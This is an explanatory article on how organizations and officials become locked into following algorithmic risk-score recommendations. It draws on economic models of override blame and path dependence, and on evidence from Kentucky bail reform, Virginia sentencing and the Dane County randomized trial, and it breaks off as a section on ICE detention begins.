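# Institutional lock-in around AI recommendations

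## What lock-in is and what makes an override costly

Institutional lock-in around AI recommendations occurs when an organization keeps following an algorithmic system's recommendations, or keeps the system itself, because departing from it has become costly, whether or not the system is still the best choice. Agencies and companies use such systems in hiring, policing, sentencing, welfare and credit decisions. In many of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that this person usually had no say in whether the employer adopted the system but is still responsible for the outcome. The employer often expects faster work as well.

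Lock-in results from different obstacles for employees and organizations. An employee who disagrees with the system in one case may have to write a justification and answer for the result. An organization that wants to drop the system may have to retrain its staff and change its rules. Research on the employee's problem comes mostly from the economics of decision-making, and research on the organization's problem comes mostly from work on competing technologies and political institutions.

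### The terms, in one invented office

Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to tenants on low incomes. For each new claim, software estimates how likely the claim is to contain an error that would lead to an overpayment, and shows the caseworker a number from 0 to 100. This is a *risk score*, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person.

The office's managers have decided that the caseworker should hold the payment and open an inquiry when the score is 70 or above, and pay when it is below 70. "Hold" and "pay" are *recommendations*, the actions a system proposes once someone has assigned them to its scores or other outputs. The same score could have led to a different recommendation if the managers had set the threshold at 85, or had chosen a phone call to the tenant instead of a hold.

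A caseworker who pays a claim that scored 82 has made an *override*, a human decision that departs from the recommendation. If staff override 40 of 1,000 recommendations, the *override rate* is 4 percent. The caseworker can also get the tenant paid by changing an entry from "income unclear" to "income confirmed", which lowers the score to 64, and then following the new recommendation. This is *input adjustment*, in which an employee changes the data to get the result they want instead of openly overriding the system. The office's statistics will count the case as one where the caseworker complied.

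*Meaningful human review* is review by someone with the authority, time, information and competence to change the outcome. A caseworker with the authority to overrule any hold still lacks the time and information for such a review if they have four minutes per claim and cannot see what raised the score.

A *case-level cost* is the burden on an employee of overriding the system once. In the benefits office, a caseworker might have to fill in a form giving reasons, wait for the supervisor's approval, miss a daily target and risk blame if the claim later proves wrong. A *system-level cost* is the burden on the organization of changing or removing the system. The office would have to retrain its caseworkers, negotiate a new contract and rehire people who can check claims by hand. If regulations mention the score, someone has to amend them, and claimants whose entitlements depend on the score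 may sue.

The difficulty of overriding a recommendation can vary independently of the difficulty of giving up the software. An office might let staff override with one click and still be unable to do without the software. Another might be free to cancel its subscription next month but discipline anyone who departs from a recommendation.

### How a recommendation changes the employee's choice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model recommendations that change both what a decision-maker believes and what they want. An error made against the recommendation hurts more than the same error made with it. Economists have usually treated advice only as information, which cannot harm a decision-maker who interprets it correctly.

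The model has a safe action, a risky action and an outcome that is either good or bad. In the benefits office, holding the payment is the safe action and paying is the risky one. The outcome is bad if the claim was wrong. The organization loses *c*₁ when the caseworker holds a sound claim and *c*₂ when the caseworker pays a wrong one. The software and the caseworker each have information the other lacks. The software draws on thousands of past claims, while the caseworker has spoken to the tenant.

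Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, as the caseworker sees it after taking the recommendation into account. Paying has an expected loss of *p* × *c*₂ and holding has one of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. A caseworker who shares the organization's aims therefore pays whenever *p* is at most

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss, Δ₂, which the caseworker suffers only after paying against a "hold" recommendation and turning out to be mistaken. The threshold under a "hold" recommendation falls to

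*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂).

A matching term, Δ₁, can penalize the opposite mistake, holding a sound claim against a recommendation to pay.

If, for example, both errors do the organization 1 unit of harm, the caseworker should pay any claim with a 50 percent or lower chance of being wrong. A personal penalty of 2 units lowers that limit to 25 percent. A caseworker who puts the chance at 40 percent would therefore pay the claim without the penalty and hold it with the penalty, while believing the same thing about the tenant.

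McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the human and the machine each see one random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1. The machine recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. With the values just used, the human overrides a safe recommendation in a quarter of cases if there is no penalty and in an eighth of cases if there is one, even though the machine is equally accurate in both situations.

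They prove that a larger penalty never lowers adherence to the recommendation, and usually raises it. They also prove that a larger penalty never lowers the organization's expected loss, because the employee stops acting on knowledge that the system lacks. In some settings, the organization would do better with an unaided employee than with any recommendation at all. The damage is greatest in hard cases, because an employee who might be wrong either way can avoid the risk of a penalty by siding with the system. An employee who is certain of the answer can override without that risk. The result about expected loss assumes that the employee otherwise wants what the organization wants and weighs the evidence correctly. A penalty that deters some careless or prejudiced overrides could do good.

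Such a penalty would come partly from institutions. Bad outcomes bring audits and complaints, and an employee who followed the recommendation has a ready defense. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a doctor accused of malpractice, who has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice. Reviewers also know how the decision turned out, which can affect their opinion of the reasoning even when they try to ignore the outcome.

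Officials often risk blame for only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases a defendant against advice, that person may be arrested again, but a judge who jails a harmless defendant will probably never face the mistake, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done outside. Likewise, the benefits office will hear about an overpayment from its auditors, but it may never hear again from a tenant who gives up on a held claim.

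The other part of the answer is psychological. Under prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from textbook rationality, people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a mistake made by overriding it feels like a loss even when no one audits the decision. The distinction matters for reform because a manager can change an audit policy more easily than a habit of mind. The model alone is not enough to determine how much each source contributes in practice, though the economist Alex Albright has tested the blame explanation on bail decisions in Kentucky.

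Taking the word "hold" off the screen would not necessarily stop the system from distorting the caseworker's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess extend the model to systems that show only a score, and the distortion persists when people read a high score as advice, as a doctor might take a high predicted risk as a reason to order a test. For an employee who already sees the exact score, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort the choice. The remedies they derive for designers include issuing the distorting recommendation less often, adding a neutral "don't know", and withholding scores in the middle range, where they help least.

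A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how blame can outweigh accuracy. A caseworker who follows the recommendation on a certain claim has a 0.5 chance of making an error that somebody later notices, and one who overrides it has a 0.1 chance. An error brings blame of 2 if the caseworker followed the recommendation, because they can point to the system, and blame of 10 if they overrode it. Filling in the override form adds a burden of 1 in time and trouble.

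| | Following | Overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Blame of 2 for following, 10 for overriding | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 |
| Blame of 10 either way | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 |

In the first row the caseworker follows the recommendation, even though following is five times as likely to go wrong. In the second row the same caseworker overrides it. Equal blame does not guarantee an override. If the office lowers the blame to 2 either way, following costs 1 and overriding costs 1.2, so the form alone is enough to make the caseworker follow. Overriding costs less than following only when blame is equal and above 2.5. Unlike the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the paperwork falls on the caseworker even when the override proves right.

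### Why an organization keeps a system that is no longer the best

The usual explanation for why the office does not replace the software is *path dependence*, the process by which earlier choices make it easier to stay on the same course and harder to leave it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave lock-in its best-known mathematical form in a 1989 article on competing technologies. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), opens with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right, but once one side gets ahead by chance, other drivers join it, and soon everyone drives there. That side need not be the better one, and a small reward to individual drivers would not get them to switch.

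The formal model has two technologies, A and B, and a line of buyers who each choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B, and they arrive in random order. Every buyer also benefits from earlier buyers of the same technology, for instance because use has improved it. This is what economists call increasing returns. For a buyer who leans toward A, the two options are worth

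A: *a* + *r* × *n*_A  B: *b* + *r* × *n*_B

where *a* is larger than *b*, *n*_A and *n*_B count the earlier adopters, and *r* is the gain from each of them. This buyer abandons A once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*) / *r*. If A is worth 10 on its own, B is worth 8 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, a lead of more than 20 is enough. From that point both kinds of buyer choose B, and the lead can only grow.

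An inferior option can win even when all buyers are alike. In Arthur's example, A starts out more attractive, but B would improve faster with use. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Each buyer has chosen rationally, but together they may end up with less than B would have given them. A modest subsidy cannot fix this later, because it would have to cover the whole gap between A's accumulated value and B's starting value.

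Unlike Arthur's buyers, a benefits office reconsiders its choice, at least when the contract comes up for renewal. The work of the political scientist Paul Pierson is therefore closer to the problem. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) rejects the loose use of "path dependence" to mean only that history matters. He reserves the term for processes in which each step along a path raises the cost of leaving it for an alternative that was once just as feasible.

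Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce such processes, and the benefits office meets all four. The first is large set-up costs. The office has paid to connect the software to tax and tenancy records, and each further year of use spreads that expense over more claims. The second is learning, as experienced caseworkers know which entries tend to push a score over 70. The third is coordination, as other bodies have fitted their work to the score; perhaps the auditors use it to choose which files to inspect. The fourth is expectations. New recruits assume that the software is there to stay, so they learn to read scores and do not bother with the old manual check.

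Pierson argues that earlier investments still matter because they are still producing benefits, which is his answer to the objection that money already spent should not affect a decision about the future. The trained staff and the working data links are useful every year, and a replacement would need heavy new investment before it could match them.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a stronger objection in 1995. They argued that if a better option exists and people can recognize it, somebody can profit from backing it, so markets should make correctable lock-in rare. Pierson grants that this argument has merit for firms choosing products but thinks it is weak for public institutions. A badly run benefits office has no rival that could take its tenants. Performance in politics is hard to measure and even harder to trace to one cause. Officials tend to have short time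 horizons, and the rules for making decisions favor whatever already exists. The objection has more force for a private lender or insurer, which does face competitors. But Pierson notes that even in markets, a single firm often cannot capture gains that depend on what many other firms do.

A second hypothetical calculation shows the effect of a short planning horizon. A replacement system would save the office 2 million a year, and the office plans over a three-year budget, so it counts a gain of 6 million. Switching would cost 3 million in the first year, plus 1 million for each year of delay as more forms, staff and partner agencies come to depend on the old system. In year four, switching would cost 6 million and the office would only break even. From year five, switching would cost more than the gain the office counts.

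The old system is still worse by 2 million in each of those years. An office that planned over ten years would count a gain of 20 million and find replacement worthwhile through year 17. Staff cuts can raise the cost suddenly, creating an institutional ratchet. Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance are an example.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff equation to people who delegate tasks to AI. The value to one person of delegating, when *n* people already do so, becomes

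*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is again the gain from doing what others do. Quality now depends on adoption. It may rise at first, but past some point it falls, as unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to check the work. Even then, delegation keeps becoming more attractive as long as *r* is larger than the drop in quality that each additional user causes, divided by *C*.

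Hila describes a possible result called "delegation lock-in", in which careful users give up checking because they cannot keep pace with colleagues who don't check. The argument is purely theoretical and mainly about individuals using chatbots. Hila sees institutional rules, such as audits and requirements to show sources, as the way out. In the benefits office, rules can reduce lock-in or worsen it, depending on whether they reward caseworkers for checking a recommendation or penalize them for disagreeing with it.

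### Reading a low override rate

Suppose the office's caseworkers override 2 percent of recommendations. Lock-in could explain this low rate, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The recommendations may be right, in which case following them is *justified reliance* and overriding more of them would lead to more mistakes. Or the caseworkers may trust the system too readily and neglect other evidence, which is called *automation bias*.

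People can over-trust an automated aid even when there is no penalty for overriding it. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which people diagnosed faults with the help of an aid that worked well for a time and then gave a wrong recommendation. Without any threat of an audit, all the participants were complacent to some degree, looking at too little of the information they needed to check the aid's advice. Heavy workloads probably make over-trust worse in real offices, and they also make overriding more costly, so both can lead the same caseworker to follow a recommendation.

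They do make different predictions.

| Explanation for the low rate | Employee's view after seeing the recommendation | If overriding becomes cheaper | How the followed recommendations turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Agrees | Rate hardly moves | Better than the employee's unaided judgment |
| Automation bias | Agrees | Rate hardly moves | Include errors that a look at the file would have caught |
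| Costly overrides | Often disagrees | Rate rises | Include errors that the employee had noticed |

The most direct test is to change the cost of overriding while keeping the recommendations the same. The office could waive the supervisor's approval for a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare override rates. A higher rate among those teams would point to case-level cost, but not conclusively, because staff might take the waiver as a sign that managers doubt the software.

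The office could also ask caseworkers for a private judgment before they see the recommendation and again afterward. If their second judgment still differs from what they then do, something other than belief is driving the decision. If their judgment has moved toward the recommendation, the office needs outcome data to tell whether they learned from it or trusted it too much. Those data are hard to get because the office seldom finds out whether a tenant whose claim was held was entitled to the money. It could get them by fully investigating a random sample of claims, regardless of score.

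If many claims score 68 or 69 and few score 70 or 71, caseworkers may be adjusting inputs to keep scores below the threshold. If so, the override rate understates how often they disagree with the recommendations.

A high override rate does not rule out lock-in either, because an organization can keep paying for a system that its staff ignore. Adensamer and colleagues cite Angèle Christin's research on criminal courts and web journalism, where managers praised their new systems while employees avoided them as much as they could. To establish lock-in at the organizational level, an investigator would need evidence about the organization's choices, such as an evaluation that found a better alternative, followed by a decision to keep the existing system because of the contract, the retraining or the legal risk.

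## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the defendant without requiring money, or may set money bail, which the defendant has to post before leaving jail. The legal purpose of bail is to protect the public and to get the defendant back to court. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail without a conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

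Kentucky judges had access to risk scores for decades before the state attached a recommendation to them. When the legislature added one in June 2011, the scoring method stayed the same. This makes Kentucky one of the few places where researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score.

### How a Kentucky judge sets bail

At the time of the reform, a pretrial services officer employed by the courts interviewed each defendant in jail and filled in a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reproduces its 12 yes-or-no questions, whose answers add up to a score between 0 and 24. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, by far the most of any item. A score of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

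A defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which is moderate risk. If the officer also cannot verify that the defendant has sufficient means of support, the checklist adds 1 point, which makes the defendant high risk.

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer could give the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants without the money for bail could not pay an agent to post it.

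### What House Bill 463 changed

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in Kentucky's jail and prison population. The law required judges to consider each defendant's risk level, where doing so had been optional, and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

The recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail was a large change from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent of cases. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted more people out of jail.

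A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but in practice a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Unlike officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the judge did not have to persuade a supervisor. Judges faced almost none of the paperwork and approvals that make overrides difficult in many offices, so any sizeable effect of the recommendation would need another explanation.

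The recommendation is part of a statute, so removing it would be harder than overriding it. The scoring tool has been easier to change. Kentucky replaced a six-question checklist with the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment in 2006, changed the new tool's weights in March 2011, and switched in July 2013 to the Public Safety Assessment, which many US counties use.

### What a recommendation could add to a known score

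Albright argues that House Bill 463 should have changed nothing if recommendations only provide information. Judges could already learn that a defendant was at low or moderate risk, and the new recommendation followed automatically from that label. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, release without money bail should have become more common, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

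In Albright's model, a judge weighs the cost of keeping someone in jail against the blame for releasing someone who then misses court or gets arrested again. The judge sets money bail when

*P*_d × *c*_d < *P*_m × *c*_m

Here *P*_d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *c*_d is how bad that is for the judge. *P*_m is the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, and *c*_m is the blame the judge then receives. A judge who sets money bail is never blamed for misconduct, because if the defendant pays, leaves jail and commits a crime, the judge appears to have been right to be strict.

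Suppose that money bail has a 0.5 chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge would count as a loss of 2, and that release has a 0.2 chance of leading to misconduct, which would bring the judge blame of 10. The judge's expected loss is 1 from money bail and 2 from release, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share responsibility with the legislature, the blame might fall from 10 to 4. The expected loss from release would then be 0.8, and the judge would release the defendant despite having learned nothing new.

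The penalty for mistaken overrides in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is probably weak in Kentucky, because when a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release, nobody can observe the mistake. Judges therefore risk little by overriding such a recommendation, although following it can protect them. A recommendation to detain should be harder to override, since any crime by the released defendant would be public.

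### Albright's estimates

Albright uses about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, a period when the scoring rules did not change. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. Albright leaves those offenses out because this provision could have affected which people came before judges.

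The broader of the two designs is *differences-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation in June 2011, and high-risk cases did not. If judges had become more lenient in general, release without money bail should have risen in both groups. It rose by 15 to 17 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of about half from a base of 31 percent.

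The two groups were not diverging before the reform, but the pre-reform data cover less than three months because the scoring rules had been revised in March, and a trend is hard to detect in so short a period. It is more persuasive that the change began when the law took effect and appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

Defendants with a score of 2 differ from those with a score of 18 in many ways. Albright therefore also compares defendants just on either side of the cut-off between 13 and 14, who have nearly the same score, though only those at 13 receive the lenient recommendation. After the reform, scoring just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points.

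The recommendation changed at that cut-off, but defendants with a score of 14 were also labelled "high risk", and more of them had earlier felony convictions. Both differences existed before June 2011, when the jump was 6.5 points. The *differences-in-discontinuities* design subtracts that earlier jump from the later one, which leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released 16 percent without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

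House Bill 463 had also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may never have asked for before. In that case, part of the 6.2 points would come from those judges hearing the label for the first time. To estimate how many judges already used the label, Albright looks at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Cut-off | What differs across it | Jump before reform | Jump after reform | Difference |
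|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14) | Risk label and felony records; after the reform, also the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6) | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If the label's effect was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, judges had been using the label in about 80 percent of cases before the reform (7.9 / 9.9). The other 20 percent of the label's effect must be subtracted from the estimate for the recommendation. At the upper cut-off, the label's effect is at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.8), so the deduction is at most 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50 percent.

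The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which comes from a small and statistically uncertain difference. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the label could account for the entire effect under the same arithmetic.

Misdemeanor cases in which the defendant had no risk factors, about 7 percent of the total, provide a check that does not rely on that figure. A judge would have known that these defendants were low risk even without a label, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

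### Blame and its rivals

These results make it hard to explain the recommendation's effect as new information about defendants. Blame is one explanation that fits. As Albright told McKay, some of the responsibility for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature that recommended it. There are others:

- The recommendation may have told judges what the label meant. A judge who heard "moderate" did not hear what chance of rearrest it stood for, and may have inferred from the law that the chance was acceptable. This cannot easily explain the rise among people with no risk factors.
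- Judges may have followed the law out of duty. House Bill 463 made release the default in a statute, which carries more authority than advice from a software vendor.
- Agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. A few spoken words are a small burden, but the entire decision took only minutes.
- The recommendation may have become the judge's reference point, so that setting money bail felt like a departure even when nobody would criticize it.

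Albright's data cannot separate duty, effort and reference points from blame, because each would raise release rates for the same defendants at the same time. The Minneapolis Federal Reserve, where Albright works, has a summary of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* on its website that attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is broad enough to cover all four explanations.

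More direct evidence of blame comes from outside Kentucky, and some of it is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match his risk assessment.

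Elections offer a better test because they make visible mistakes more damaging to judges without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their release decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra adherence did not noticeably protect the public. The pattern is consistent with judges following detention recommendations because they fear blame for ignoring them, but it would look much the same if judges simply became harsher before elections.

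Judges can also decide when a score is useful to them. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, but errors in the score can undermine that legitimacy. Such selective use would help explain how a recommendation in Kentucky could have a measurable effect even though judges often overrode it.

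### Why release rates hardly moved

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, first studied the Kentucky reform in a 2018 law review article and was not much impressed by its effects. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. Within a couple of years, it was lower than before the reform.

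Their figures and Albright's measure different things. Albright counts decisions not to require money, while the 4-point rise includes everyone who left jail, even those who paid. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months after the change. If release without bail rose that much more than total releases, many of the people the reform helped would probably have paid and gone home anyway, so it saved them money but did not change whether they were released.

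The later decline may also be consistent with Albright's result, which measures how judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. If judges became stricter with everybody, release would fall while the gap between the groups remained. But a legislature that wants fewer people in jail cares about the total, and by that measure the reform failed.

Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37 percent, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Overrides this frequent are incompatible with strong lock-in around the recommendation in individual cases, and if judges were locked in to anything, it was their older habit of requiring money bail.

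The recommendation was the same statewide for everyone with the same score, but judges were free to ignore it, and their differing responses also affected racial gaps. Albright found in the 2024 draft that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. Stevenson had earlier found, similarly, that uneven local responses widened racial gaps. Albright suggested that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. The 2025 version of the paper leaves this analysis out.

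Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002, it adopted a statewide risk assessment to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of nonviolent offenders, so judges could give them probation, community sanctions or a shorter jail term. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of eligible offenders diverted in this way went from 34 to 33 percent. Of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion, the median judge diverted about 40 percent, the strictest about 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Some judges may have lacked local alternatives to jail, but diversion rates were low even in many of the state's most populous counties.

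Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to judges' incentives. Kentucky's judges have to win elections and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them, so both have reason to avoid looking lenient. Stevenson and Doleac contrast these states with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a wider bail reform that included a risk assessment. Governors appoint New Jersey's judges, and both governors of the period supported the reform. Because New Jersey made several changes at once, its experience cannot show how much the appointments mattered.

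Kentucky also got around its judges' reluctance by automatically releasing some people arrested for low-level offenses, without bail or a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the program cut their total hours in detention by 43 percent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Automatic release avoids the blame problem because no judge makes the decision, but it also removes the chance to notice an unusual case.

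### Overrides before the case reaches a judge

Court records show what the judge did with a recommendation but may not show how the officer arrived at it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. Forty-eight of the interviews were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same checklist under the same state department.

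Virginia's officers can override the system's recommendation if they see aggravating or mitigating circumstances, but they must justify the override to the court in writing. This requirement is heavier than the few spoken words Kentucky asked of judges, and it leaves a record. Many of the people Riley interviewed also described shaping the inputs or results outside the formal process, and Riley counts both as overrides.

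One Virginia officer explained how much discretion a single question about employment allows. The rule requires 20 hours of work a week, or care for a child or relative. The officer did not care whether the defendant paid taxes on the income, because he thought the question was about whether work gave structure to the person's time. A colleague who insisted on official proof could score the same person differently. Neither would necessarily be acting in bad faith, so it is hard to distinguish interpreting a question from adjusting the answer.

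Some of the discretion belongs to people who never see the score. Virginia's officers interview defendants in jail and rely on guards to bring them. Pretrial staff in one jurisdiction suspected that guards sometimes claimed a defendant had refused the interview, to save themselves the trouble. The defendant then came to court without a score, and a public defender told Riley that a note about lack of cooperation counted against the client in court. Tools that don't require an interview avoid this problem, but they still involve discretion. The Public Safety Assessment uses earlier violent convictions, so somebody has to decide which local offenses count as violent.

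Riley's findings matter for the Kentucky estimates because officers there knew the point total and judges did not. In the example above, 1 point for unverified means of support moved a defendant from 13 to 14 and removed the recommendation to release. If officers began to score borderline defendants more generously after June 2011, their scoring could explain some of the effect that Albright attributes to judges. There is no direct evidence of this, and Albright found that the difference in felony records across the cut-off was nearly the same before and after the reform. That makes it less likely that officers moved many defendants across the cut-off, but it would not reveal a few generous answers about employment.

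### The case for making overrides costly

So far, an override has mostly meant a missed opportunity to release someone. But whether overrides should be easy depends on what information judges have that the algorithm lacks. A judge might hear that the defendant has a sick child or has threatened a witness, but might also react to the defendant's face or to vivid details in a police report that don't help predict what the defendant will do.

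Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made override decisions that were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study covered a single US city, with data beginning in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

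Measuring this is difficult because a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. If researchers compare the people a judge released with those the algorithm would have released, they lack outcomes for anyone the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods to estimate these missing outcomes. Such methods generally rely on cases being assigned to judges partly by chance. If a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants, the people whom only the lenient judge releases provide evidence about how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved.

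McLaughlin and Spiess argue against penalties on the assumption that overrides draw on good private knowledge. If most overrides do not, as this result suggests, a penalty could improve decisions by discouraging them. For example, a legislature might require a written reason or a second opinion for each override, or publish each judge's override rate.

Placing the same burden on all judges' overrides would also discourage the 10 percent whose overrides are better than the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose that nine judges each cause 2 extra incidents of misconduct a year through overrides, while a tenth prevents 10. A rule that halves everyone's overrides would prevent 9 incidents and cause 5, a net gain of 4. If the tenth judge had been preventing 20, the same rule would cause a net increase of 1 incident. The choice of policy therefore depends on what share of judges do worse than the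 algorithm, how much worse they do, and how often they override. A court with good outcome data could try to identify its better judges and give them more freedom, though elected judges might object to being ranked.

An algorithm's accuracy also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does, but the cut-off for recommending release may still be too harsh or too lenient. Making recommendations harder to override would then enforce the cut-off along with the ranking. In Kentucky, the cut-off reflected the legislature's wish to have more defendants released, and judges resisted.

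### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors used an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test whether showing judges the Public Safety Assessment changes their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that the judge at a defendant's first appearance chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. Judges received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of eligible cases. Randomization removes a worry that applies to the Kentucky data, that something else changed on the day the recommendation was introduced.

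In preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the risk assessment had little overall effect on decisions. It appeared to make decisions more lenient for women at any level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggested that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary, unless a county places great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. If the recommendations were too harsh, penalizing overrides in Dane County would have led to more needless cash bail.

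The trial does not refute Albright's result. It compared cases with an assessment and recommendation to cases with neither, whereas the Kentucky reform added a statutory default to a score that judges could already obtain. A county's experimental printout gives a judge less protection from blame than a state law does. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects, such as those for women and men.

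It can also hide an effect on difficult cases. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three misdemeanor cases pending, one over an attack on his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call", said he would go along with the assessment and ordered a signature bond. McLaughlin and Spiess expect a recommendation to have the most influence in hard cases like this one. One hearing cannot confirm their prediction, and the commissioner may simply have found the assessment informative.

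A newer trial of the same tool in Utah could help to distinguish useful overrides from poor ones. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out a method for comparing decisions made by a judge alone, a judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. The researchers have all the information that judges had when they decided, including the text of police affidavits. This makes it easier to account for what a judge may have noticed in the file, which is largely missing from Kentucky's records.

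Dane County expanded its use of the assessment before the final results were published. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the assessment for eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. For the previous two and a half years, only half of them had received one. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), came four years later.

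## Detention recommendations at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport, and decides whether to detain them while their cases are pending. The law requires ICE to detain some of them, including people with certain criminal convictions. ICE can detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without a bond. Regulations require officers to consider in each case whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond.

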